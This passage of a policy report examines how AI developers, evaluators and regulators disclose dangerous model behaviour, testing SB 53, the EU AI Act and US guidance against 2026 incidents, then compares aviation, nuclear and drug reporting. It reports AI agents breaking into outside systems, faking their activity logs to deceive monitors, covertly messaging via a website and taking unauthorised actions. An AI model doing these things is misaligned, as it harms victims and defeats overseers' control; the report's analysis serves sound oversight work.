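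METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the assessment but no money. Anthropic is, however, paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

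Access also makes assessors a target for attackers. In March 2026 thieves stole a key METR used to run public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. Companies can reduce this risk by having assessors work on company equipment in company offices. Anthropic has given six METR employees both, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

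### What OpenAI's assessors can and can't report

OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but thinks OpenAI may be walking back the pledge.

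The most serious restriction is on Transluce, which will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. An internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and under these terms Transluce couldn't have told the public about a similar danger.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so those directors will learn more than the public does. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. Toner had complained that directors had almost no way to judge the company's safety processes. A report that managers can't edit before directors see it is a good answer to that complaint, provided the directors read it and act on it.

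Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects staff from having casual remarks published and readers from gossip. But employees' memories are the main source for some facts, such as whether anyone objected to a decision, and OpenAI can keep those facts out of the report by declining to attest to them. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

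Apollo Research calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the deal. This emphasis is justified because an assessor who can announce a redaction removes the doubt that protects silent companies in Dye's model, without revealing the redacted fact to rivals.

Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent scrutiny. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

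OpenAI can also ask all four assessors to delay publication. Its principles for assessors include time to fix findings first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). How reasonable a delay is depends on the finding. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit and developers can feasibly fix, from behavioural flaws such as unreliability. Developers get advance notice of the vulnerabilities, as is normal in cybersecurity. But if a model tends to mislead its users, there is often no quick fix, and users are better off knowing.

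Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack resources or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The published terms don't require either company to change a model or pause its use when an assessor finds a problem.

### Government testers

Government bodies test models too, mostly with the developers' agreement. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with both and had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as the versions it was considering for launch. It said it reported the findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so readers of the cards see only what OpenAI chose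 to include.

The institutes sometimes publish their own findings. In late 2024 they released joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that they had tested before release. The American body also published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, which it could do without DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download them. A tester that depends on a company for access to an unreleased model has more to lose by publishing. The UK institute still published its finding about Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, which suggests that it can publish some embarrassing results without ending its relationship with Anthropic.

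American testing became harder to follow as the government took a larger part in decisions about releases. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that by July 2026 both technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's own lack of transparency. It also reports an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies can test a model against classified systems, which no private assessor could do. But they have good reasons to keep the results secret and little obligation to explain them. The public learned of the Mythos Preview result only because a senator mentioned it at a hearing.

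### What rivals tell each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found. The tests put models in difficult, high-stakes simulated situations, often over long conversations. One finding, VentureBeat reports, was that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than a Claude model, a result unfavorable to Anthropic. Anthropic argued that companies benefit from comparing findings because no single team can think of every useful test. Neither company had to explain how it built its models, which avoided the usual objection to sharing with competitors. But the tests covered only models that customers could already use, so neither company learned what the other was running internally.

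Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a standing agreement to share more sensitive warnings. The agreement, which the Forum announced in March 2025, covers flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

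Competition law is a reason to keep to that list, since rivals who exchange prices, launch dates or product plans can look like a cartel. A safety warning can also reveal product plans. For example, a warning that an unreleased model has a dangerous new ability gives competitors a rough idea of what is coming. A company can make the warning safer by describing the danger and how to test for it, and leaving out the model and its schedule.

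The incidents of 2026 were an obvious occasion for such warnings, but there is no public sign that OpenAI warned other members about what its staff had seen in May and June. Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's public statement in July. Members may have exchanged other useful warnings in private, but the available evidence suggests that developers learned more from each other's public statements than from the agreement.

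### Partners, customers and software maintainers

Much less is public about what companies tell the cloud providers that host their models and the businesses that build on them, because the terms are in private contracts. Large customers can usually request security auditors' reports under a confidentiality agreement. These reports mostly cover how a company protects customer data, with little about whether a model might deceive someone or misuse its access. For that, business customers rely mainly on the system card, like everyone else, and on their own tests.

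Cloud partners have more bargaining power, but some are also competitors. Amazon and Google both host Anthropic's models and develop their own. Anthropic has to tell them enough to run a model securely, but has a commercial reason to tell them little else. Project Glasswing avoided this conflict by letting partners use Mythos Preview on their own software without learning how Anthropic had trained it.

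The rules are clearest for disclosure to software maintainers. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes. This worked reasonably well when an expert needed weeks to find a serious flaw, but an AI model can find a great many at once, so the maintainer has to fix them all over the same period.

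OpenAI has a five-stage plan for handling flaws that its models find, based on work with PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That seems right, since they know which companies run the affected code and which of them can keep a secret. But it gives volunteers another difficult job, and anyone they leave out stays exposed for longer without knowing it.

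Practice appears to affect how quickly companies disclose problems. Security teams have decades of practice at reporting bugs in other companies' software, but very little at reporting a break-in by their own company's model. In July OpenAI took a day to tell a software maker about the flaw behind the takeover of its internal system, but weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, although that portal also had a flaw that needed fixing.

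## The legal duties, tested on the 2026 incidents

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary. California and the EU already require some disclosures, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. But Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the three states' shared definition of an incident. A company's agents could therefore break into somebody else's computers without the company having a clear duty under state law to tell anyone.

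The table lists the main rules written for AI. OES is California's Office of Emergency Services.

| Rule | Who is bound | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety framework | Large frontier developers | Having a frontier model; any material change to the framework | Public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Company can redact, for example for trade secrets or security | Up to $1 million per violation |
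| SB 53, transparency report | Frontier developers (only large ones must include risk results) | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | By release | Company can redact, as above | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million |
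| SB 53, incident report | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | OES, or another suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, incident report | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | State authorities | 72 hours, from 2027 | Set by each state | Set by each state |
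| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Nobody (voluntary) | Control incident or near miss | Affected parties, government and public | None binding | None binding | None |

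### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large ones. A start-up with plenty of investment but little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a fine under the act.

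The fines aren't much of a threat to large developers either. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Lawmakers had cut the maximum fine from $10 million. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the cut among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

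A company's own safety framework may pose a greater legal risk. Large developers must comply with the framework they publish, so promises that used to be voluntary become legally binding. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and then didn't publish them for its latest models. This is only an allegation, but it points to a weakness in the rule. The act lists the topics a framework must cover without setting a standard for any of them, so a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

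A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party, and a system card can serve as the report. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its staff use. Instead, large developers send the OES a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public.

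This duty depends on an assessment, so it could discourage companies from assessing, as Arnold and Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). California partly guards against this by requiring companies to explain in a framework how they assess internal use, and to follow that framework.

Companies can redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was fair.

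### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury. Another is losing control of a model, with the same result. OpenAI may well have lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, so neither applies.

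The act also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The attack resembles conduct the act lists as catastrophic, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. But the harm would also have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and nothing at Hugging Face came near that.

Lawmakers chose this high bar. According to the committee's analysis, they narrowed some categories to events that actually result in harm.

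The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but it need not cause injury or damage.

When Arnold and Llerena applied this wording in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Mission Local reports that METR's August investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a natural example of deceiving a monitor, so the deception condition is now much easier to meet. The attack probably also counts as happening outside a test designed to provoke deception, since OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack.

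Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible harm, and that this attack was a long way from mass casualties. But the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded control, which are both on the act's list, and they hid some of what they did. A developer that sees its models do all this at once could reasonably conclude that a much worse incident is more likely than it had thought.

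Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office didn't go through the definition clause by clause in either statement. The requirement for harm rules out three of the categories. The deception category also looked weak at the time of the hearing, because METR didn't publish its findings about the logs until 16 days later. The office's view is still defensible given what is now public, but it's no longer obviously right.

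A company has to work out whether its model was deceptive, and what the deception demonstrates, before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because officials need reports to find out these things.

Even if the duty had applied, it would have added little. OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, so its report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after its public statement. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

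A deadline would have mattered more for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team had documented by August 12. If California defined an incident more broadly, its 15-day deadline would have passed by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. A 72-hour deadline would have passed by August 15. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the victim. It lets California officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and doesn't list foreign governments.

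### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should make it slightly easier for a company's lawyers to approve a report.

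The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition. A serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit any of them neatly. It harmed nobody's health. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but it isn't obviously critical infrastructure, and there is no sign of irreversible disruption. A breach of fundamental rights would be easiest to show if the agents had taken personal data, but as far as is known, they took mainly code and credentials. That leaves serious harm to property, and lawyers could dispute whether the break-in caused it.

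The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory that recognised its agents on July 20 would have had until July 25. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be, while Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition covers even this one.

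Whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested is also disputed, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as a central question in the case. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the attack, which favours applying the exclusion. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did attack a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well. If the exclusion applies, the duty to report would not cover the stage at which most of the 2026 incidents happened.

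A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but didn't send a formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used it for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. OpenAI also hadn't reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

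Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly and reporting only its worst case, which would be a plausible reading of the law. The RubyGems incident also shows that a duty to report works poorly when the company disputes the facts, because a company that can't confirm an attack has no serious incident to report.

#### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after the office judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions covered security,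 outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

These requests may prove more useful than the duty to report. The company decides what is relevant in an incident report, whereas officials choose the questions in a request, including ones that METR had agreed not to examine. But the office knew what to ask about largely because the incidents were already public.

### The US federal position

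The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). In October, after Anthropic reported the visa forms, the Trump administration's AI task force tried to create one by announcing that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Aydogan reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) that the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement. A few days later, according to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Companies therefore had no official process for reporting incidents for at least those few days.

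The next day, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, the last three of which concern telling affected parties, the government and the public. It also defines what companies should look for better than the state laws or the EU Act do. A *control incident* occurs when an AI agent takes significant action that nobody instructed it to take, and this compromises limits its operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or maintain human oversight. An action doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into it. The guidance also covers near misses.

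The definition doesn't require an injury, a financial loss or an outside victim. It clearly covers the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents. It probably also covers the agents that OpenAI's staff saw using the internet without permission in late May. Google's Gemini case should count too, because the definition doesn't depend on why the agent acted.

The false police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic's staff hadn't told the model not to submit forms, so the classification would depend on whether their other instructions implied such a limit and whether a single false tip is "significant". The guidance leaves severity scoring to future work.

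SB 53 provides a way to make federal guidance binding. The OES can accept a federal document in place of the state's incident rules if the document is intended to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company that chose to follow the document and then failed to meet its standards would be violating state law. California could in principle use the October guidance this way, but a company that disliked the guidance's broader definition could stay with the state's rules.

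Outside audits also depend on a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September and promised several layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows what standards the audits should apply.

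Congress could replace these promises with legal duties. Merken and Scarcella describe one bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. They also describe a proposal that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence of a company's precautions. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

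### Investors, data breaches and deception

Some older laws apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. Under SEC rules, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but an incident is less likely to be material to a very large company. Paying for the damage at all three companies that Gemini got into would probably have little effect on shareholders of Google's parent.

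Anthropic moved closer to being subject to these rules in October, when it filed for a planned public share offering. A company selling shares to the public has to describe the material risks of buying them, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Companies can also have to disclose their finances in detail. Fortune reported that a November filing by Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. A company has to disclose a safety problem in similar detail only if the problem could affect the investment. A danger that falls mainly on outsiders may never become material, so the gap in the unravelling argument remains.

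Data-breach laws protect some of those outsiders. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add duties in fields such as healthcare and finance. Most of the known AI incidents don't appear to have exposed such information. Where one did, the organisation that held the data would usually have to notify people, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the breach. When Claude got into another organisation's database, for example, any notice to the people whose data was in it would probably have depended on Anthropic telling the organisation first.

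The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which Merken and Scarcella say could include concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Both rules are easier to apply to a false statement in a system card than to silence, so a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing and publishes nothing may not have broken any law.

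### Proposals for reform

OpenAI is among those asking for stronger rules. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026), requesting that it "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, makes seven proposals. The table shows one way each might have affected the 2026 incidents and an obvious difficulty with it.

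| Proposal | Possible effect in 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials hear of OpenAI's June warnings before the July attack | Minor reports could bury important ones |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | No dispute over whether the EU duty reaches a model under test | Companies provoke bad behaviour on purpose in tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Investigators examine OpenAI's response as well as its agents | Few people have the skills, and they would need access to secrets |
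| Make agents easier to trace to a developer | Hugging Face learns sooner whose agents attacked it | A misbehaving agent might hide or fake its identity |
| Specify which records companies must keep | Investigators can go back to May | Storage costs and users' privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies report before they finish investigating | Victims may lose evidence |
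| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI has to justify restarting its tests on July 7 | Officials need the expertise to judge a fix |

Legal duties that covered training, testing and internal use would probably do the most good, because most of these incidents began there. Specifying which records companies must keep is less ambitious, but it would be cheap, and every investigation depends on those records. Independent investigations would cost much more, but they would fix the main weakness of the Hugging Face inquiry, which was that OpenAI chose the dates and questions.

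Near misses need a narrower definition than some researchers use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm but didn't. A company running billions of tests might produce thousands of such events a day. The federal definition is more practical because it covers only events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies combine and anonymise some of these reports. A regulator could then get a quick warning when an event reached an outside system, and a quarterly list of the rest.

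A pilot is a sensible way to introduce safe harbours, because nobody knows how much they would increase candour. Legislators could begin by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes.

None of the seven headline proposals is a duty to warn the victim, though that would have been the most useful duty in the Medicare case. The federal guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties, and legislators could make that a requirement with a deadline of a few days.

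*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), makes the case for keeping California's approach. It describes a dilemma in which rules made too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and publish the results, and government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

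This is a good argument for not writing detailed technical standards into law, but a weaker defence of SB 53 as passed, because the act relies much more on trust than on verification. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and an earlier, vetoed bill would have required them every year. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly accept this criticism and say California needs stronger outside assessment and enough information about serious incidents.

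One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the OES, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the law. These moves show how few experts California would have to choose from as independent verifiers, though they don't show that the report was biased.

The report and GovAI's proposals are compatible because California could keep letting companies design their own precautions while requiring them to report more of what goes wrong. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the state's technology department to recommend changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. But that review covers only which models and developers fall under the act, so the legislature would have to take up the definition of a critical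 safety incident separately.

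## Disclosure duties in aviation, nuclear power, medicines, chemicals and finance

Much of what GovAI proposes for AI already exists in older industries. Nuclear operators must report near-failures, a government board investigates aircraft accidents, and pilots who report their own mistakes can often avoid a penalty. The table compares the main US duties with the confidential schemes that operate alongside them.

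| Duty or scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accidents | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or a listed incident | Immediately; written report on an accident within 10 days | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The board's findings | Courts can't use the board's reports in damages suits |
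| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Any actual or possible safety problem (voluntary) | None, but 10 days to qualify for a waived penalty | NASA | Reports without names | Anonymity, and a waived penalty for many honest mistakes |
| Nuclear plant events | Shutdowns, use of safety systems, conditions that could have disabled them | 1, 4 or 8 hours; written report within 60 days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Most notices and reports | None in the reporting rules |
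| Nuclear peer reviews | Regular visits by staff from other plants | About every two years | The plant and an industry institute | Almost nothing | Confidentiality |
| Dangers found in drug trials | Serious, unexpected reactions; worrying animal or laboratory results | 15 days, or 7 for some deaths and threats to life | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and everyone running trials of the drug | Usually little at the time | A report isn't an admission that the drug caused harm |
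| Drug-trial results | End of main data collection in a covered trial | One year | ClinicalTrials.gov | The results | None |
| Chemical dangers | Information that reasonably supports a finding of substantial risk | 30 days | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Notices, minus valid trade secrets | Staff can go straight to the EPA |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Use of listed chemicals above set amounts | Yearly, by July 1 | EPA | Each site's releases | None |
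| Cyber incidents at listed companies | Incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | Investors, through the SEC | The filing | Company can omit details that would hamper its response |
| Bank examination | Routine supervision | Set by examiners | Bank regulators | Formal orders, but not ratings | Confidentiality |

### When the clock starts

*Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), lists the events an airline must report immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), so the airline doesn't have to judge how dangerous an event was first. They include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and damage of over $25,000 to property other than the aircraft. Any death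 or serious injury also counts, and the rule specifies which broken bones are serious, excluding simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose. The airline gives whatever basic facts it has. It must send a written report within ten days of an accident, but after a lesser incident only if the board requests one. In the meantime, it must keep all its records of the event, including internal memos.

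Nuclear operators also have to report safety systems that might have failed. Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, an operator has one, four or eight hours to notify the NRC, depending on the event. The eight-hour group includes any condition that could have prevented the plant's systems from shutting down the reactor or containing radioactive material. A single broken part doesn't count if a working backup was available, which avoids many trivial reports. While an event continues, the operator has to report anything about the plant's behaviour that it doesn't understand. It also has four hours to notify the NRC if it plans a news release about a safety matter.

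The operator must then file a written report within 60 days. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the report to cover the cause of each failure (if known), how staff discovered it, how they will prevent a repeat, and any known similar events at the same plant. The list of earlier events can reveal that an operator ignored a warning. NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of reactor rules in July, so some details may change. The newer rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* contain much the same duty to give immediate notice.

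A company testing a new drug on people is less certain what caused a reaction, because patients in trials are often already ill. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires the company to report a serious and unexpected reaction if evidence suggests that the drug caused it. One case of liver injury can be enough. The company must also report findings in animals or cell cultures that suggest a significant risk to people. It sends the report to the FDA and to everyone running a trial of the drug, so that those who can still protect patients know of the danger.

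A company must file an ordinary report within 15 days of deciding that the information qualifies. It must report an unexpected death or threat to life within seven days of first receiving the information. A slow internal review can therefore postpone the deadline for an ordinary report, but not for the most urgent reports.

Chemical companies have 30 days to report a substantial risk to health or the environment under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* says the duty has no exemption for small businesses or research. A company doesn't have to search for evidence of such risks, but EPA guidance says negligence or "intentional avoidance of information" is no excuse. This reduces the advantage that companies get from not knowing in Dye's model. According to EPA, the deadline was 15 days until 2003, and the guidance is overdue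 for an update.

The number of chemical risk notices is manageable. PolicyRisk's *EPA Requests Renewal of Chemical Risk Notification Collection Rules* puts the latest count at 552, up from 343. But EPA warns that the data in them can be too sparse or incomplete to assess the risk properly, which is to be expected when a regulator asks for information early.

The SEC leaves each company to decide whether a cyber incident is material, but companies may be poor judges of what investors need. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, OReilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on the form companies use to announce important events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Strauss and colleagues propose adding a separate item to the form for AI incidents, which would at least make it harder for companies to report only good news about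 AI.

### Safe harbours and confidential reviews

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began after a crash that a warning about an earlier near miss might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people aboard died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had alerted its own pilots, but there was no good system for alerting TWA's.

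The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme the following April. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency soon handed the raw reports to NASA, to keep reporters anonymous and increase the flow of information.

A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can report it to NASA. Staff first check the report for crimes and accidents, which they pass on to the authorities with names attached. Otherwise they return the strip that identifies her, which serves as her receipt, keep no copy, and delete anything else that could reveal who was involved. They report urgent hazards to the FAA without names. NASA doesn't let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

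The FAA can't use the report against her, but it can still act if it learns of the mistake another way. It may record a violation. It will impose no fine or suspension, however, if all of the following are true:

- the mistake was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal incompetence
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years
- she sent the report within ten days

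The programme therefore protects the report almost completely but only partly protects the conduct it describes. A similar programme for AI would avoid much of the danger that a safe harbour leaves victims with nobody to sue. But pilots mostly fear losing their licences, while AI companies have more to fear from lawsuits, which the FAA's waiver does not affect.

Aviation workers file tens of thousands of reports a year with NASA's reporting system, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. It is much harder to show that the system has prevented crashes. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved, and there is no similar American aviation industry without the system to compare against. Because people choose what to report, analysts also can't use the reports to work out how common a problem is.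 The best evidence is probably about incentives to report. When the FAA moved to narrow the system's protection for reporters in 1979, critics told Congress that officials would learn less and safety would suffer. People kept filing reports, so full immunity apparently isn't necessary to get them to do so.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each site about every two years. The institute keeps their findings and grades confidential, so engineers can speak frankly to people who understand the work. Chief executives have a reason to press a weak operator to improve, because one accident could turn the public against all of them.

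Peer reviews add to public oversight of nuclear plants without replacing it. Anyone can still read the event notices, and the NRC has its own inspectors on site. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) suggests giving the inspectors about 250 square feet of office space, and the operator has to give them immediate access to the plant. The operator can't withdraw that access after an awkward report, whereas an AI company could withdraw an embedded assessor's access.

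Bank examiners rely more on secrecy. They read a bank's internal records and give it a rating, which the bank is not allowed to publish. This encourages candour and avoids panics, but it can hide slow supervision. The Federal Reserve later acknowledged that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors hadn't known about them. The case shows that a well-informed regulator can still fail to act in time. It isn't clear evidence for openness, because publishing the warnings might only have started the bank run sooner.

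### Late trial results

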